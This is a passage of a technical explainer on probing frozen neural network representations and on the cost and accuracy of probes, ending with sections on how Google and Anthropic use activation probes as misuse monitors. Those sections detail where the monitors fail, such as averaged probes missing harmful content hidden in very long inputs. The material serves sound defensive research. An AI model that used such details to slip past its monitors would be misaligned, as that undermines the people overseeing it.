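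Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear heads were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a head on both the real task and the control task.

The control score is a flawed measure of a head's capacity to memorise because it also depends on the representation. To memorise a tag for each word, the head must first identify the word from its vector. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this dependence by repeating the control task on a network with random weights, where accuracy fell substantially for all three kinds of probe.

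Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal solution to the task is therefore a lookup table of the tags seen in training. Choosing heads for high selectivity means choosing heads that are bad at memorising, even though learning a vocabulary is largely memorisation. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences.

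### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how difficult it is for a head to reach its accuracy. They consider the fewest bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both already have the representations. The easier the labels are to predict from the representations, the fewer bits the sender needs.

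In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block uncompressed. Both then train the same head on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the head gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and the first block has 10, which take 10 bits. If a head trained on those gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer for each of the other 90, they take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits. If it gives a probability of 0.5 instead, the total is 100 bits. Two heads with the same final accuracy can therefore have very different description lengths, depending on how many examples they needed to reach it.

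The second method, the variational code, measures the head's complexity directly. Alice sends the head's weights and then the labels compressed using the head, so a head that needs many precise weights makes the message longer.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a head that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, the layer below the two that process context, the head was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But sending the random tags with the online code took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags. The variational code, which removes unneeded units during training, led to the same conclusion. On ELMo's first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the head's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

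They also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights everywhere above the word embeddings. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer was 97.8% with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, a difference of only 2.1 points. The description length was about half as long again with the random weights, at 294 kilobits compared with 192 for the trained ones.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Accuracy ranked ELMo's first layer above its second with one seed and below it with another, while description length always ranked the first layer higher. Description length still depends on the type of head and the dataset, so it measures how usable a representation is under those conditions rather than a property of the representation alone.

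### Simple probes or the best available probe

Researchers disagree about which head to use for measurement. Hewitt and Liang argue for selective heads, which in practice are usually simple. If a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible head with enough data can learn any task from it, so its accuracy shows nothing about what the backbone has done. Others favour linear heads because a linear head finds information in a form the rest of the network could easily use. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who warned in 2018 that a more complex head may infer features the network itself doesn't use.

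Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information in the representation, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. A weak probe can miss information that is there. For example, a linear probe often failed to read the first of six numbers from the GRU, even though the GRU could repeat all six in reverse. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the answer, because no probe can predict a label from a representation that has no information about it.

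Hewitt and Liang found that a linear head did better on ELMo's second layer than on its word embeddings, but a multilayer head did not. They took this as a sign that the multilayer head, which is less selective, was hiding a real difference between the layers. Pimentel and colleagues reply that both layers contain the information, and that the linear head's result shows only that it is more accessible in the second.

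Both descriptions of the ELMo result can be true, because one side is measuring whether the information is present and the other how easy it is to extract. The best available head is the right choice for measuring presence. But Pimentel and colleagues' theorem shows that presence is nearly guaranteed, and they accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about BERT. They recommend that future work study ease of extraction, but admit that they don't have a definition of it. V-information provides one, but it depends on the choice of V, and no choice is neutral. Belinkov describes a compromise from a later paper by Pimentel and others, which is to test a range of heads and report how accuracy changes with the head's complexity.

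### Why random networks allow linear readout

Even with a linear head, accuracy alone does not show how much the backbone has learned, because many properties can also be read linearly from a wide network with random weights. Each unit in such a network computes a fixed nonlinear function of the input, and the head learns a weighted sum of these functions. The more units there are, the more functions the head can fit, and with thousands it can approximate almost any smooth function of the input.

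Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, prove a version of this. They assume that the target z(x) is smooth enough to equal an average over all possible random units:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for the random weights of one unit, ψ_ω(x) is the unit's output, and β(ω) is the weight that the average gives it. A network with d random units is a sample of d terms from this average, and a linear head can compute the sample's mean. Like any sample mean, it gets closer to the true average as d grows. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have and R is larger for more irregular targets. To predict k targets with a total error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

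d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

For example, 1,000 random units suffice for one target with K = R = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. Many real networks are about this wide, but R can be much larger for properties like an object's identity, so the theorem doesn't show that random networks match trained ones in practice. Testing that requires an experiment with a random network of the same architecture.

### Reverse R²

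A property can be perfectly readable and still account for a tiny part of a representation. To measure its share, Kutluozen and colleagues run the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts the factors z (the properties of interest, such as the positions of objects) from the representation, and they call its score forward R². The reverse regression predicts the representation from the factors:

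R²_rev = 1 − E‖φ(x) − (Az(x) + μ)‖² / E‖φ(x) − E[φ]‖²

where A and μ are the matrix and offset that give the smallest error. Reverse R² is the fraction of the representation's total variance that is a linear function of the factors. Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated activations of equal variance, of which two are the factors themselves and 98 are unrelated to them. A linear probe reads the factors perfectly, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02.

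Even a representation that encodes the factors as strongly as possible may not reach 1. A linear function of r independent factors varies in at most r directions, so it can't explain more variance than lies in the r directions where the representation varies most. This gives a ceiling,

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the representation's principal components, from largest to smallest. If these are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and there are two factors, the ceiling is 8/10, and a reverse R² of 0.4 is half of what is attainable.

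Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the measure in a simulation with two factors, both drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed random layer turned these into 256 cosine waves, and a small network with one hidden layer turned the waves into a representation. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two factors through a linear readout, with or without a penalty on large weights. The table shows the results for representations of 1,024 numbers.

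| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained, no weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

Forward R² can't distinguish these networks, because even the random one reached nearly 1 at a width of only about 100. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, so a weight penalty makes training move the factors into the directions with the most variance, which raises reverse R². In the penalised network, the top two directions held 99.6% of the variance.

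The random network's top two directions held only about 25% of its variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is roughly four fifths of the ceiling of about 0.25. The factors account for a small share of the network's variance mainly because that variance is spread over hundreds of directions, not because the factors are missing from the leading ones. Reverse R² and its ratio to the ceiling can give different impressions of the same network, which is a reason to report both.

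### Positions of people and animals in drawn scenes

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained image encoders on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The factors are the 12 position coordinates of these six figures. The dataset has 10,000 scenes in each of two drawing styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle and the other with two horses.

Linear probes on DINOv3's 768-number summary vector recovered the positions with an average forward R² of 0.88, but reverse R² was only 0.18. For the same architecture with random weights, forward R² was 0.33 and reverse R² was 0.02.

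The random network's forward R² of 0.33 is misleadingly low. The probes used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, with the same penalty strength for both networks. The random network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so its probe needed larger weights to make the same predictions and incurred a larger penalty. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the random network's forward R² to 0.66 but raised DINOv3's only to 0.91. Reverse R² barely changed. With the cross-validated penalty, DINOv3's forward R² is about 1.4 times the random network's, and its reverse R² is still roughly 8 times as high.

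An appendix to the study reports the same measures for the raw images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table averages over both styles and uses the cross-validated probes for the two networks.

| Input to the probe | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Same network, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

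Raw pixels beat DINOv3 on two of the three measures and nearly match it on the third. Each person and animal moves within its own lane, so a linear probe can find its position from the pixels that change. Training greatly increases the share of the representation devoted to positions compared with random weights, but a similar share was already available in the input pixels, so these scores alone are poor evidence that DINOv3 has learned a concept of position.

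The transfer test between drawing styles is more informative. The experimenters trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, after subtracting each style's average activations. They scored it by correlation because activations differ in scale between the styles, so a probe can rank positions correctly but get their scale wrong. For this test they averaged DINOv3's patch vectors. DINOv3's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the random network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. On the animals, DINOv3 reached about 0.76 across styles, and the random network was near zero. Some of the directions that encode position in DINOv3 therefore carry over from a dolphin to a horse, which would be surprising if the probe relied on features specific to one style. The pixel comparison covers only forward and reverse R², so we don't know how well raw pixels would transfer.

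Trained networks don't always transfer better than networks with random weights. CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, had a correlation across styles of 0.34 with its trained weights and 0.31 with random ones. ResNet-50 did worse with its trained weights (0.27) than with random ones (0.46).

Reverse R² also varies widely between datasets. On 3D Shapes, which shows one object against a plain background, it was 0.11 for DINOv3 and 0.67 for the random network. In such simple images the factors account for most of the differences between pixels, and a random network that stays close to its input preserves those differences. For two of the six pairs of encoder and benchmark, changing only how the factors were encoded changed which network scored higher. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against using reverse R² to rank encoders.

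On photographs of celebrities, with 40 attributes such as hair colour and glasses as the factors, pretrained encoders reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and random ones 7% to 11%. Training clearly increased the share, but most of the attainable share still went to things other than these attributes. This is reasonable for a general-purpose encoder, which has to represent much more than any one list of factors. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher forward R² on SVG-World but lower reverse R², so a smaller share doesn't mean a worse representation.

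### Whether the backbone uses the information

How much of a representation a property takes up does not show how much it affects the output. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk explain this by noting that a network's last layer usually multiplies the representation h by a matrix W, so any part of h that W maps to zero has no effect on the output. For example, if h = (3, 5) and W = (1, 0), the output is 3 whatever the second number is, but a probe can still recover the 5.

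Networks can also pick up information that is useless for their task. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' representations.

How usable a property is may partly indicate whether the model relies on it. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties with shorter description lengths. But a 2020 study by Tamkin and colleagues found a mismatch between the features that probes read best and the features that mattered most during fine-tuning.

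Testing reliance directly requires changing the representation and checking whether the output changes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing, as opposed to classical probing, which looks only for a correlation. The main methods are removal, patching and steering.

Removal deletes the directions that a probe uses. If the probe's weight vector is w, the new representation is

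h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

In the first section's example, h = (2, −1) and w = (0.8, 0.5), so w·h = 1.1, ‖w‖² = 0.89, and h′ is about (1.01, −1.62). For this and every other input, w·h′ = 0, so the probe gives the same answer to all of them. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so experimenters repeat the step several times before they run the rest of the network on what remains.

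In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed information about parts of speech and syntactic relations from a language model's representations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that they used the change in the model's performance to estimate how much the information contributes to its behaviour. Belinkov reports that removing a property that probes could read with high accuracy didn't always cause a large loss in performance. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on a property.

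An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite view. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They then used the probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations so that the probe became more accurate. This had little effect on the model's predictions in general, but improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses.

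The two results are compatible because few words in ordinary text depend on a difficult case of agreement. Removing a feature that a model relies on in those cases can therefore have little effect on its average performance. A removal test that measures only the average can miss this reliance, so it should also measure performance on examples where the property matters.

Removal can also be incomplete. Deleting linear directions leaves any nonlinear trace of the property, so if performance doesn't change, later layers may have used that trace. Deletion may also remove other properties that share those directions, and their loss may explain a fall in performance. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from deletion alone, but not which of the overlapping properties mattered. Belinkov describes how Feder and colleagues tried to solve this by training one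 probe against the backbone to erase the property and another with it to protect properties that should stay. Their method updates the backbone's weights, so it measures the effect on a modified network rather than on the frozen one.

Activation patching replaces part of the network's activations on one input with those from another. For example, when a model processes a sentence with a singular subject, the experimenter can insert activations from the same sentence with a plural subject and check whether the verb changes. The inserted values are more realistic than the result of a deletion because they come from the network itself. But they carry over every difference between the two inputs, so the inputs have to differ as little as possible apart from the property being tested.

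Steering adds a vector to the activations to push them in a chosen direction. Lee and colleagues mention that increasing a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, made the model write about the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but they may not depend on it for ordinary inputs, where the activations may never move that far.

Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and others in which, with a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors, the direction a linear probe uses to read a concept and the steering direction that changes it can be derived from each other. The proofs apply only to the last layer, and most probes and steering vectors use earlier ones.

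The distinction matters most when a probe appears to reveal a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies whether a language model's activations midway through a story contain information about later events. If a probe can predict a later event, the model may be planning it. But the information may be there because it helps predict the next word, and the event may follow from what the story has already established. The paper therefore tests separately whether a probe can predict an event and whether steering changes which events occur. It also notes that the case for planning would be stronger if steering affected both the later event and the text that prepares for it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) similarly runs separate tests for technical drawings: whether probes can read geometric constraints from a language model, whether the model chooses correctly between two answers,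 whether changing the activations affects its choice, and whether steering can control it.

### When a linear probe misses a linear feature

A low score is also hard to interpret. The information may be present in a nonlinear form, but a linear probe can fail even when the representation is an exactly linear function of the features. This can happen in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

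A single activation that stores two yes-or-no features is enough to show the problem. Let each feature be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let the activation be

h = x₁ + 2x₂

The four combinations of x₁ and x₂ give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h determines both features. A linear probe can recover x₂, which is 1 when h is above 1.5. But x₁ is 0, 1, 0 and 1 as h increases, and no single threshold separates the zeros from the ones, so a linear probe cannot recover it. A small nonlinear head could easily recover both features.

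Real networks have thousands of activations, and usually only a few of their features are active at once, which reduces the overlap. A linear probe may therefore work on typical inputs but fail on unusual combinations of features. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. Their own measures don't solve this problem, because reverse R² gives little weight to rare or low-variance features. For those features, they suggest transfer tests or a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns to describe each representation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set.

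## What is saved by training only the head

Freezing the backbone can reduce the number of trained parameters, backbone passes and labelled examples, as well as the storage each task needs and the time the head adds at inference. Training few parameters doesn't guarantee that the other four are low. A linear probe may still need tens of thousands of labelled examples, and a head that reads every token may need more stored activations than fit in memory.

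### The arithmetic for a backbone of 8 billion parameters

Suppose a language model has 8 billion parameters and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear head for a yes-or-no label has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each of those numbers plus a constant. A head with one hidden layer of 256 units has about 1.05 million, made up of 4,096 × 256 weights into that layer, 256 weights out of it and 257 constants. Rank-8 LoRA on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains two matrices of 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 parameters.

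LoRA trains a sixteenth as many parameters as the multilayer head here but takes more computation. Its weights sit inside the backbone, so training has to backpropagate the error through every layer between the output and the adapted matrix.

A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token, which is 16 billion per token here. Sending the error signal back through the frozen layers takes about as many again. One forward pass over a training set of 10,000 texts, each 200 tokens long, takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A linear head can then train on the stored vectors, one per text, and 100 epochs (runs through the training set) add only about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. Three epochs of LoRA in the first layer need three forward and three backward passes, or about six times the compute of the single forward pass. Full fine-tuning also computes a gradient for every weight,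 so three epochs take about nine times the compute of that pass.

| What is trained | Trained parameters | Storage at 2 bytes each | Training compute, in forward passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,097 | 8 KB | 1 |
| Head with 256 hidden units | 1.05 million | 2.1 MB | 1 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one matrix | 65,536 | 131 KB | about 6 |
| Whole backbone | 8 billion | 16 GB | about 9 |

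The backbone needs only one pass over the data because φ(x) stays the same from epoch to epoch. But images are often randomly cropped or recoloured during training, which changes φ(x), so the backbone has to run again in every epoch. *Attention, Please!* trains its heads for 90 epochs, which would mean 90 passes instead of one. Comparing many frozen encoders also takes a lot of compute. Alrasheed and colleagues trained no video encoder, but their six experiments took about 2,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

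A linear head needs one stored activation vector for each of the 10,000 texts, which takes 82 MB in total. An attentive head needs one for every token, which takes 16 GB.

The storage saving grows with the number of tasks. A hundred linear heads take up less than 1 MB, while a hundred fine-tuned copies of the backbone take up 1.6 TB. *Efficient Probing heads*, published by billpsomas on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers trained heads for 37 frozen image encoders without the encoders. Each head works only with its own backbone, so it comes with the settings needed to rebuild that encoder from the original source.

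The number of labels needed depends more on the task than on the size of the head. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler confidence estimates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used about 70,000 prompts, all written by language models, to train linear probes that detect requests about biological weapons. Generating such a dataset takes many passes through a large model, and the probe's parameter count doesn't reflect that computation.

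### How attentive heads use their parameters

*Attention, Please!* introduces efficient probing, an attentive head with several learned queries instead of one. It works in three steps:

1. Each query weights the patches by dot product and softmax, as in a single-query head.
2. A learned matrix transforms the patch vectors and splits the result into as many blocks as there are queries. Each query computes the weighted average of its own block.
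3. The head joins the averages into one vector and passes it to a linear classifier.

Suppose an image has three patches with vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The first number measures how much a patch looks like a beak, and the second how much it looks like a tail. The queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and for simplicity the matrix in step 2 changes nothing. The first query gives the patches scores of 2, 0 and 0 and weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so its weighted average of the first number is 1.57. The second query's weighted average of the second number is also 1.57. The classifier receives (1.57, 1.57), whereas plain averaging would have given (0.67, 0.67). In experiments with eight queries on a real encoder, different queries gave high weight to different parts of animals, such as tails, beaks and feet.

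Older attentive heads multiply each patch vector x by a matrix W before comparing it with a query q. This is unnecessary, because (Wx)·q = x·(Wᵀq), and Wᵀq is a vector of the same length as x. Efficient probing learns that vector directly. With 12 queries on an encoder whose vectors have 768 numbers, this replaces 590,592 parameters with 9,216. Both heads reached 75.1% on ImageNet, but the older one had 1.95 million parameters in total and the newer one 1.36 million.

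The table compares ways to adapt one encoder, MAE ViT-B, to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| What is trained | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the summary token | 0.8 million | 67.7% |
| Efficient probing, pooled vector of 96 numbers | 0.2 million | 70.3% |
| Efficient probing, pooled vector of 384 numbers | 0.75 million | 74.9% |
| Efficient probing, pooled vector of 768 numbers | 1.4 million | 75.6% |
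| Best version of LoRA in every layer | 1.95 million | 76.7% |
| LoRA and efficient probing together | 0.85 million | 77.0% |
| Whole network | 87 million | 83.6% |

The smallest attentive head is more accurate than the linear head and has about a quarter as many parameters. A linear head needs 768,000 weights to map 768 activations to 1,000 classes. The small attentive head first reduces the pooled vector to 96 numbers, so its classifier needs only 96,000 weights. The two versions with LoRA are slightly more accurate still, but training them requires gradients through the backbone. The 83.6% for training the whole network comes from MAE's original paper, which used different training settings, so freezing may not explain all of the eight-point gap.

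MAE's loss compares predicted pixels with real ones, patch by patch, and doesn't directly train the summary token to describe the whole image, so MAE's information is spread over the patches. DINO's loss applies to the summary token. Replacing the linear head with efficient probing therefore adds 7.9 points for MAE but only 0.5 for DINO.

Larger attentive heads mostly bring small gains. Efficient probing was more accurate than a full transformer block used as a head, and it used less than a tenth of the computation. Training even a large head, such as the 15.9-million-parameter one Alrasheed and colleagues used, takes far less computation than fine-tuning its encoder would.

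### Fine-tuning can lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning usually beats linear probing when the test data resemble the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on ten image benchmarks, starting from encoders that already had good features, and found that fine-tuning often loses when the test data differ from the training data. On familiar data, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On out-of-distribution data, such as sketches instead of photographs, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

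A network with two inputs shows why. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained backbone computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 1. In every training example, x₂ is 0. Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 2. The prediction becomes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct for all inputs, including those where x₂ is not 0.

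Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together. With small training steps, both rise to √2, or about 1.41, so their product is 2 and the model fits the training examples perfectly. But b₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is always 0 in training and b₂ therefore gets no gradient. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is wrong for new inputs where x₂ isn't 0. Fine-tuning has adjusted the feature only for the directions that occur in the training data. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and prove that it occurs in larger linear networks when the pretrained features are good and the new data differ enough. Stopping the training early doesn't prevent it.

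Their remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error left and b₁ doesn't move. In their experiments on real networks, this order changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and scored 1 point higher on familiar data and 10 points higher on unfamiliar data. Training the head first adds little computation.

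The advantage of freezing depends on both conditions. When Kumar and colleagues used an encoder with weaker features, or a test set very similar to the training data, fine-tuning could do better on the new data as well. *FACT* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, builds on their result by treating feature distortion as a reason not to fine-tune the whole network from the start.

Freezing the backbone does much worse when its features are a poor fit for the task. *LARGO* (2025) tested models on answering questions about images. Linear probing scored 43.7% on the familiar dataset, while LoRA scored 64.9%. LoRA also scored higher on all five unfamiliar datasets, averaging 40.8% to linear probing's 24.5%. Training the head first and then fine-tuning gave 64.2% on the familiar dataset and averaged 40.4% on the unfamiliar ones, so the order of training made little difference here.

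These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues. Their frozen features were within 2 points of fine-tuning on familiar data, while those in the question-answering test were 21 points behind, so preserving them was much less worthwhile. A large gap on familiar data is probably a sign that a frozen backbone will also do badly on unfamiliar data, although these two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

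Heavy augmentation of the training images can also make a frozen encoder's features harder to use. *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that it made linear probes worse and scattered the encoder's vectors for each class. LoRA could adapt the features to the altered images. The evidence for the scattering is a two-dimensional plot of 15 classes, made with a method that can distort distances, so it only weakly supports scattering as the reason the probes got worse.

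### Frozen features and confidence estimates

For a language model's confidence in its own answers, whether a frozen backbone is enough depends on the type of question. Kapoor and colleagues trained three kinds of confidence estimate on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. All three predict the probability that an answer is correct:

- **Probe:** a small multilayer head reads the last layer of the frozen model, which has processed the question and the proposed answer.
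- **LoRA:** the same kind of head, with rank-8 LoRA added to the model.
- **LoRA with a prompt:** the adapted model receives a question in words asking whether the answer is correct, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" give the confidence.

Comparing the first two shows what adapting the features adds, and comparing the last two shows the effect of asking in words. Kapoor and colleagues tested all three on six models using MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, in both its usual multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the answer options.

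On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe beat the methods that need no training, such as asking the model how confident it is. On open-ended questions, good results required both LoRA and the prompt. The probe transferred poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Even when trained only on multiple-choice questions, LoRA with the prompt did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on them.

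Classifiers given only general-purpose sentence embeddings, with no activations from the language model, did about as well as the frozen probe on open-ended questions. So the probe may have extracted little from the last layer that wasn't available in the text. The probe read only that layer, and the best layer for a probe is often earlier, so the rest of the frozen model may still contain the missing information. A fairer test of freezing would search over layers before adding LoRA.

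The adapted models take more compute to train and run. Each LoRA training run took one to three GPU-days. The adapted model is also separate from the one that writes the answers, so the system has to switch weights and process the question and answer again, whereas a probe can use activations from the original pass. Fine-tuning needed a penalty to keep the adapted model's predictions close to the original ones. Calibration error averaged 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it. AUROC hardly changed (0.702 against 0.716), so the penalty mainly improved the stated probabilities rather than the ranking of answers.

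### The time a probe adds in use

A linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter model adds 8,192 FLOPs per token to the backbone's 16 billion, or about one part in two million. The real delay can be larger because the serving software has to find the right activations, copy them and sometimes wait for the probe's answer. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live models, gives the delay per generated token as roughly

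m × (t_c + t_p)

where m is the number of vectors the probe reads, t_c is the time to copy one and t_p is the time to process it. Reading three layers at 0.1 milliseconds for copying and 0.2 for the probe adds 0.9 milliseconds per token, whatever the size of the backbone.

That formula applies to an inline probe, where the model waits for the probe's result and can stop before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no waiting time, but its warning may come after the model has written more text. Khatri also notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, processes requests from many users in one batch, so waiting for a probe on one request delays every request in the batch.

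Some heads also depend on a second network that isn't included in their parameter count. A linear classifier on 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder has about 16,000 weights, but computing those features from 4,096 activations takes an encoder with about 65 million weights per layer. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) avoids most of this computation by computing only the features that each probe uses, 3.8 on average, and combining them with simple logical rules. With 1,000 of these probes running at once, the language model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. Average accuracy over 24 tasks was 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for probes that used all 16,000 features from one layer. However, the small probes could use features from any layer and token. When they were limited to the last token at the same layer as the larger probes, they were 7.6 points behind.

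### Google's probes and long inputs

Google and Anthropic use probes to detect requests for help with serious harm. The usual alternative is a separate language model that reads each conversation, which can nearly double the cost if it is as large as the model it monitors.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting cybersecurity misuse on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. Long inputs caused difficulty. Some harmless examples contained more than 900,000 tokens, whereas the short harmful examples had fewer than 10,000.

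The table shows how often each method missed harmful long inputs and flagged harmless ones. The last column is the average error over all tests, with false alarms on ordinary requests weighted ten times as heavily as missed harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
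| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging fails on long inputs because the relevant part has little effect on the average. Suppose ten consecutive tokens score 4, all others score −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. The average is 1.5 for an input of 20 tokens but −0.995 for an input of 10,000. The windowed probe instead computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 4 in both cases. However, taking a maximum gives longer inputs more chances to trigger a false alarm. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed no harmful long inputs but flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

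Training directly on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the activations of a million-token input take about 8 GB per layer. The full set of activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving data in and out during training. The windowed probe, trained only on short inputs, was nearly as accurate.

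The paper calls its probes better than language models in one place and comparable to them in another. "Comparable" is safer, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than any single probe in the results table, though the error bars are wide. A system that used the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

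### Anthropic's probes as a first filter

The 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, in which a copy of the model's last layer is retrained and the original is left unchanged. They estimated the extra compute at 0.1% for a linear probe, 4.25% for the retrained layer and 25% for a separate classifier. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' real dimensions confidential. The retrained layer performed about as well as the 25% classifier. The best probes performed better than a separate classifier using 2% extra compute but worse than one using 9%, so freezing every layer lost some accuracy but saved most of the compute the retrained layer added.

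*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors conversations as the model generates text, using a probe that reads every layer. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, such a probe takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

The probe has to score every token, but each training label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, because half its labels are "harmful". The training loss therefore gives more weight to tokens with high scores, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. The probe also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so one unusual token doesn't trigger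 it. Both changes reduced the share of harmful conversations it missed.

Scoring every token gives a harmless session many chances to trigger a false alarm. If a session has 100 independent checks, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) therefore sets its thresholds by the false-alarm rate for whole sessions, since one false flag can interrupt harmless work.

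Anthropic's system reduces the harm from such errors by using the probe only as a filter. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the conversation, and the system combines both scores. During a month of testing on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version that ran a separate classifier on everything.

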